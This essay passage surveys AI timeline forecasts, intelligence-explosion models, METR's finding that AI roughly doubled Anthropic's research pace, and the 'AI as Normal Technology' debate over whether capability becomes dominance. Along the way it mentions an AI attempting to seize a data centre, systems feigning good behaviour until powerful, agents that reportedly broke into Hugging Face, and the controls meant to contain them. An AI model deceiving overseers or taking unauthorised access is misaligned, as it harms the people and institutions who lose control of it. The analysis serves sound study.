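The calculation assumes that Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours, that the doubling time stays constant, and that month-long tasks are harder than day-long ones only in the way that day-long ones are harder than hour-long ones. The first assumption matters least, because if the true horizon was already 32 hours, the date comes forward by only one doubling time. People disagree about the second. METR reports that a constant doubling time described models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did, and that it has seen no evidence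 of a slowdown. But METR also points out that growth that will eventually level off looks the same as constant doubling in its early stages.

Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied similar methods to other work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Horizons grew at similar rates across these domains but differed greatly in length. METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so an AI system with a one-month horizon in software could have a horizon of an hour or less in another field.

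Even if AI reaches a one-month time horizon as forecast, it won't necessarily be able to dominate people. METR's tasks have clear instructions, automatic scoring and no opponent. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. People would resist an AI's attempt to rule them, and a single mistake could end it. An agent that fails half the time can keep rewriting a program until it works, but a failed attempt to seize a data centre would warn the owners.

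A long horizon is better evidence about how much damage a system could do and how fast research could move. The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and a system that could carry out a month of such work would be harder to contain. A system that could do a month of a programmer's work could also do much of the work of building its successor, which is why the horizon is so important in *AI 2027*.

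### The date of the automated coder

The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which the leading company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. The press treated these dates as a retreat. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quotes Kokotajlo as writing that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

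About three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. After seeing Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought the milestone required, from an 80% success rate on three-year tasks to the same rate on one-year tasks. At his doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, and it was based on his impression of one model. The AI Futures Project conceded in August that nobody knows which horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

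So in August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no effect. The simple version of the method assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028. But today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, taken from a METR study, would delay it to spring 2030.

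A third method extrapolates the leading company's revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured the answers it already believed. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

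Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast dates again on November 10, 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. By their estimate, the AI-driven part of that speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They would consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They give no new date for the automated coder, but it should arrive no later, because an AI that can replace the researchers should also be able to replace the programmers.

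In January, Lifland expected automated programming in the early 2030s, and by November he expected something harder in 2027. This is a large revision on little evidence. METR's range for Anthropic's speed was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and METR published in a hurry and warned of possible errors. A forecast that moved by several years within one year may do so again, in either direction, though Lifland may well be right to change his mind this much when the evidence changes.

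### Forecasters who expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well experts predict, surveyed a panel on AI in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 2047. These dates leave out the possibility that AGI never arrives, so they make it look nearer than the panel thinks it is. The experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%.

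The panel's definition was also demanding, requiring the AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, including judge, therapist and diplomat. Forecasts of an automated coder in 2027 and an AI of this kind in 2050 are hard to reconcile only if the first would lead quickly to the second, as the *AI 2027* group thinks it would. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. Much of the gap between 2027 and 2050 therefore comes from disagreement about what happens after coding is automated.

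Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, argues that the second stage would be slow. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report on the dates forecast in early 2026, quotes him as saying that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario, and that the enormous inertia of the real world would delay any complete change in society. His argument applies more strongly to factories and governments than to research inside a company, where the product is software and the same people make and use it.

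Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two long-running questions about when general AI will arrive. In July 2026 the forecasters' date was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also pass tests such as assembling a model car. The second date is slightly later than the 2031 that Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). The AI Impacts survey's date for machines that beat people at every task has become earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest round. The two groups' forecasts are now closer together, mostly because the survey's date changed.

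The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives no year, but it treats three courses as plausible up to 2030: progress could slow down or stall, continue at the present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI begins to speed up research. Almost any forecast fits within that range, but the report still weakens confident claims that strong AI is not imminent, because a large group of experts could not rule out sharp acceleration.

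### The warnings of November 2026

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that what people do over the next year will greatly affect the future. He warned that AI could soon automate AI research and that people might lose control of what follows. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, had recently said that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reported both statements.

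Neither Hinton nor Wang predicted a superintelligence within a year. Hinton was talking about the time left for making laws, which could run out long before a dangerous machine exists, since laws take years to pass and enforce. Wang was apparently reacting to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, and nobody had verified the proof. Wang sees unreleased systems, but he also runs a laboratory that gains when people believe in its product. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down.

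Other scientists were unmoved, including the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who wrote that there is "no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Her second point doesn't depend on the first, because somebody could use AI to dominate a country whether or not AI could ever do it alone.

### Predictions that failed in both directions

People have been wrong about the arrival of strong AI for as long as the field has existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty for one to beat the reigning champion in a match. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better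 within five years, but hospitals still employ them. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. In May 2026, Anthropic said that AI wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's own software. Amodei's prediction did not come true by its deadline, but it was much closer than Simon's.

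The sceptics' record on specific tests is poor. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed that a machine would need perhaps ten more years to beat a top player. AlphaGo did it in two. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of AI scores on a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and about 50% by 2025, but a model reached 50% in June 2022. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. The institute now says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to give less weight to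 its date of 2050, but not enough to justify adopting 2027 instead.

These examples are not a fair sample, since people remember the most embarrassing predictions. A survey that asks everyone the same questions in advance is better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the 2025 survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. According to the AI Futures Project, which worked on the analysis, respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to reach 88% by the end of the year, and it reached 81%. The respondents, who follow AI closely, also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

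Still, predictions of rapid AI progress failed worst when they were about machines that could do everything or replace a whole profession, while sceptical predictions failed worst when they were about a single well-defined test. A job includes many tasks that no test covers, so a machine could pass every radiology exam and still be unable to do most of a radiologist's daily work. This pattern favours the sceptics on strong AI as defined here, but less so on AI research, where much of the work is programming and experiments that a computer can score.

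The dates set by two well-known early predictions are close. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of that at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in 2024 that models would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a 2026 forum post, lists his forecast as unresolved because coding agents had become strong but none had yet been shown to carry out a whole research project alone.

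## Estimates of how far AI can speed up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is the main route by which strong AI could arrive suddenly, without people designing each step. *AI 2027* relies on it, as do many other forecasts that strong AI will arrive soon. Its speed depends on how much further progress each improvement in AI produces. Several people tried to estimate this in 2026, and their estimates differed widely.

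### Good's argument and Bostrom's formula

I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. He reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine would also surpass people at designing machines, so it could build better ones than they can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Good left implicit the step in which the process repeats, with the first machine designing a second, the second designing a third, and so on. But Good's premises don't settle how large the later improvements are. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the improvements can go on forever, but their total will always be less than twice the first one.

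A post on the blog of CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, makes a similar point using chess, where more computing power brings diminishing returns. If the speed of improvement rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence grows over time *T* like *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than linearly. The post does not prove that designing machines is like chess, but the possibility is enough to show that "unquestionably" is too strong.

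Nick Bostrom put the matter into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

*dI*/*dt* = *O*/*R*

The left side is the rate at which intelligence *I* increases. *O* is optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, its resistance to improvement. At first, human researchers supply all the effort. As the system takes over their work, *O* rises with *I*, and if *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially.

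Resistance need not stay constant, however. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) argues that a system may find the easy improvements first and then have to search longer and longer for the rest. If resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. For example, if *I* starts at 1 and effort always equals *I*, then after ten units of time *I* reaches about 22,000 with resistance fixed at 1, but only 11 with resistance also equal to *I*, because effort and resistance cancel out.

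Benthall also argues that a machine cannot get far by rewriting its own software. He treats intelligence as skill at prediction, which a machine can improve in four ways: calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Rewriting software can improve accuracy only until the calculations are exact, and speed only up to the limit of the hardware. The starting assumptions are, by definition, whatever the machine did not learn from data, so it has no intelligent way to improve them. Further gains have to come from hardware and data, which the machine must get from the outside world.

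These limits exist, but Benthall does not show that current systems are near them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. An AI system inside a company also doesn't have to improve itself unaided, because the company buys chips and data for it. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. He shows that an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly resistance to further improvement rises, which is an empirical question.

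### When the loop sustains itself

The simplest version of the problem has one number, *g*. Suppose each unit of progress causes *g* further units, because better AI helps with the next piece of research, and each of those has the same effect in turn. As long as *g* is below 1, one unit of progress becomes

1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1/(1 − *g*)

The total is 1.25 for *g* = 0.2, 2 for *g* = 0.5 and 10 for *g* = 0.9. At *g* = 1 it has no limit. AI can therefore speed up research greatly without an explosion. An error in *g* changes the total much more when *g* is close to 1.

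Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, have a fuller model. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if a company hired nobody and added no computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. In the version that they fill in with data, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

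- **The return on research.** They assume that research effort has tripled every year and that the efficiency of training methods has too, so they put this at 1.
- **The gain in capability from better methods.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points, and in their units this number is 6.5.
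- **The gain in research effort from each extra ECI point.** They have "almost no evidence" for this one.

The product exceeds 1 if each extra point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than that.

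For a rough estimate of the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff very probably exaggerated. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The result depends heavily on which figure one believes:

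| Gain in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength *g* | 1/(1 − *g*) | How much stronger the loop must get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 | 7.3 times |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 3.6 times |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 | 1.8 times |

In this model, if staff and computing power keep growing steadily and the three numbers stay the same, the loop eventually multiplies the growth rate of training efficiency by 1/(1 − *g*). If staff and computing power stop growing while *g* is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing. Even the table's values of *g* are probably too high, because they treat a gain in staff productivity as an equal gain in research effort, but research also needs computing power for experiments.

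The return on research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that training methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would roughly double the return and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the estimate of 9%. But OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but the inputs are too uncertain to rule out that it already is. They also expect the loop to get stronger, since each newer model has helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

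### Naam's estimate

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If his "strength" is comparable to *g*, then *g* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and one unit of progress becomes 1.11 to 1.25 units. This conversion is only rough, because he argues from diminishing returns at every step of the research, which a single fixed *g* leaves out.

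Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation requires a loop less than twice as strong as today's. In their model, Naam's range corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points. A reader who trusts the METR survey more than Anthropic's staff would therefore reach an estimate close to Naam's, even without accepting his other arguments.

Much of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas METR found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at that rate on coding tasks of three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but he doubts that this explains such a large gap. He concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

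This is good evidence that AI cannot yet run a research programme alone. It is weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because a system that needs help every 15 minutes could still double a researcher's output. Naam's case against an explosion therefore depends mainly on diminishing returns. He expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help, but doubts this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough.

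Naam's weakest assumption is that the loop will stay about as weak as it was when he measured it. He says he could be wrong, that forecasters have often underestimated AI, and that his conclusion should change with the data. The economist Noah Smith wrote in a November Noahpinion essay, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, that Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR has since reported an acceleration at Anthropic.

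### Bottlenecks and crowds of agents

Running far more automated researchers could get around diminishing returns. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Noahpinion, calculates that one automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a person, because it works ten times faster and runs around the clock. He compares AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving famous problems in about three years. In both fields a computer can often check the answer, so a model can train on thousands of attempts.

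In an October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam replies that more agents mostly bring speed. They get through a long list of problems sooner, but in the experiments he reviews, adding agents soon stops helping much with the hardest ones. If a breakthrough requires an idea that none of the agents can have, a million copies may be little better than a thousand. He concedes that there are few such experiments and that the returns from adding agents could change.

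Experiments are another bottleneck. An agent can write code ten times faster than a person, but it still has to wait for the chips to finish a training run. Progress can also stall when AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary processes, each accounting for half the computing cost. If AI makes one of them practically free, the whole system becomes only twice as efficient, and further progress depends on the other process. They call such an episode a growth spurt, and it could look exactly like the start of an explosion.

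The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it costs more than the last. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the evidence suggests feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Both can be right, because Garicano and Imas's costs come from a period when people did most of the research, while Eth and Davidson consider a time when AI does.

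Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce strong AI. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all abilities. An AI system might then improve its own training code every week but make little progress at negotiating or running a factory. Narrow progress could still spread to other abilities, for instance if the system discovered a method for continual learning.

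### What agents achieve in research

The companies' own tests of research ability give mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but have low success rates on complex debugging. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on research decisions. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models released in 2025.

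In a stricter test, outsiders would give agents the research questions behind papers that are not yet public, so the agents could not copy a published answer. The papers' authors would then judge the results. The test would need many papers, because an agent that could succeed at half of such projects would still fail both projects in a two-project test a quarter of the time. The authors would know the problems better than anyone, but they might prefer answers that resemble their own.

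OpenAI announced on September 6 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a security news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

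Anthropic said the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. Naam points out that, on the same chart, the share of work Claude completed entirely on its own was zero. The 26% also measures the share of work, not its speed. Progress may hardly change if Claude leads the easiest quarter of the projects, but it may change a great deal if those projects used to hold everyone else up.

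Measuring the amount of code has the same weakness. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies each researcher's output at least doubled, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and AI-written programs are often longer than necessary.

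### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

A better measure is how quickly the models themselves improve. Anthropic has set a threshold at which it plans to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic reaches this threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached it.

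METR spent 11 weeks assessing how much AI research and development had accelerated at Anthropic, with access to internal test scores, data on computing and staffing, and about 15 employees. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

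If 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, AI alone would have raised the speed from 1 to about 1.7, slightly below Anthropic's threshold of 2. The uncertainty is much larger than this gap. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

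Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

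METR's finding is still stronger evidence than anything the companies had published about themselves, and it surprised people who study the subject. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Using only the public models, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace.

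One detail in METR's report supports the sceptics. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true and research were limited by staff time, the models should have been improving far more than twice as fast. So either the employees exaggerated, or something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits the pace. METR did not find convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

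None of these measurements shows that the loop has closed. In the strict sense, it closes when AI designs its own successor without human help. Cunningham and colleagues focus on whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of staff and chips. No company has tried this, since all of them keep hiring and buying more chips. A doubling of speed would not be enough evidence, because in the simple series a *g* of 0.5 would also raise the pace to about twice its old rate, where it would level off. With *g* above 1, the pace would keep rising even after the company stopped expanding.

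## AI as Normal Technology: capability without dominance

Forecasts of AI progress concern what a system will be able to do, but a system with the skill to run a power station can't run one until somebody connects it to the controls. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, base their argument on this difference between capability and control in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly while people stayed in charge of them. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely but deny that this has to give AI power over people.

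Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism, unlike Marcus's or LeCun's, doesn't depend on limits to what AI can do. Interest in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They wrote in their newsletter of the same name that they found this strange. They had predicted that AI would affect society slowly even if its capabilities advanced fast, so neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

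### Why effects lag behind inventions

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread, which may require companies to reorganise and governments to change laws. In Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then start making simple apps with the editor, and "extreme personalization" of software comes only with diffusion.

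Different obstacles slow each stage. AlphaZero learned board games in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but they needed over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. Reliability is another obstacle. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had done well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, the treatment for sepsis.

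Institutions can take the longest to adapt. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from electric motors only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes the example of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the cars' two decades of development may only show that today's AI needs far more data than a person does, and future AI may need less. This is a good objection to the claim that product development has a fixed speed limit, but it has less force against the argument from delays in factories and legislatures, which had nothing to do with how fast a machine learns.

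### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also distinguishes intelligence from power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). When he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, someone replied that Donald Trump would then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Much of what these men can do depends on their offices and on the people who carry out their orders.

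Loss of control, in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, would take two steps: AI's growing capability would first have to give it power, and that power would then have to escape human control. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, and they propose to do it with methods that engineers already use:

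- Least privilege gives a program only the access that its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it crosses a set limit.
- Auditors test a system before its release, and monitors watch it afterwards.
- Simpler, more reliable AI systems oversee more capable ones.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues against having a person approve every action an AI takes. The approver would soon start approving actions without reviewing them, or the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

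Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important. A system could behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

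### The premises

The essay sets out a worldview and does not defend a single proposition. On the question of dominance, its reasoning can take this form:

1. An AI system needs power over the world to dominate people, and capability alone is not power. (conceptual)
2. AI systems gain power when people deploy them and give them access. (empirical)
3. Organisations give access slowly, and only to systems that have proved reliable in less important work. (empirical)
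4. People using ordinary controls, with AI's help, can stop a system that abuses its access or tries to get more. (empirical, and partly a prediction)
5. Therefore AI can become far more capable than it is now without becoming dominant.

The first premise is close to a definition, so the dispute is about the other three. Narayanan and Kapoor note that their economic argument about slow adoption is largely separate from their safety argument about control, and that a reader can accept either one alone. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is a normal technology. He agrees with them about jobs but is much more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

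### What the adoption figures show

The share of US firms that told the Census they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites the same Census question. Half of all firms will use AI by early 2031 if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or by spring 2029 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Either pace is slow compared with the models' progress on tests such as ARC-AGI-3.

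Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

In programming, where AI is strongest, software output has also grown much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Presumably people still had to test the code, decide what was worth releasing and find users for it.

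Sales and user numbers have grown much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion in 2025 and had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's weekly users doubled from 400 million to 800 million between February and October 2025.

Both sets of figures can be right if heavy users account for much of the growth. A software company that triples its spending on AI adds a lot to OpenAI's revenue but is still one firm in the Census figures. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about individuals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

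These numbers support the claim that AI spreads slowly through the economy. They are weaker evidence for the third premise, which is about access, because a firm whose staff polish emails with a chatbot counts as an AI user, and so does a firm whose AI agent pays invoices on its own. A better test would count the decisions AI systems are allowed to make without a person's approval.

### Adopters who do not wait

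The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest adopters set the pace, however slow the average one is. Hospitals were careful about sepsis software, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly, it says, without going through their institutions. It is most concerned about AI companies, governments and armed forces. If these hand over enough decisions to AI, slow adoption by most firms will hardly matter.

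This objection exposes a serious gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and needs its own study. That is reasonable in an essay about the economy, but armed forces have more physical power to hand over to AI than almost any other institution. Until someone makes the same case for the military, the conclusion holds at most for civilian AI.

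AI companies are a harder case for both sides. They adopt their own models quickly, and rules do little to slow them. However, by the first premise, a system that only does research inside a company has gained capability but not yet much power. The AI Futures Project therefore needs a further step, and suggests that a company with a superintelligence could use it to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Which side is right depends partly on how well AI can persuade people.

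### Access without permission

A system can also get access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had not adopted them. The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, although deployment may still be the usual way for AI to gain power.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, their 2026 reply to Thompson. They write that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They mean people who misuse AI, but the point applies equally to a system that attacks on its own. Their case for safety therefore depends on the fourth premise, particularly on whether new capabilities help defenders more than attackers.

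Narayanan and Kapoor cite fuzzers as an encouraging precedent. These programs find faults in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, and for years they have done this on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet they became mainly a tool of defence because the owners of software can inspect it more deeply than outsiders can. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were rough, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

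Slow adoption makes this problem worse. A hospital that takes ten years to trust AI with its patients may also take years to use AI to find security flaws in its network, while an attacker can use the latest model immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for defences in such places but say American policy on this has been underwhelming so far, so the fourth premise depends on work that has mostly not been done.

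### Can people with AI keep up with AI?

The AI Futures Project accepts ordinary controls for systems near human level but doubts they would hold much beyond it. It compares these controls to computer security, where a good password stops ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. An agency facing such an opponent must also make sure its own staff are loyal, and alignment is the equivalent for AI.

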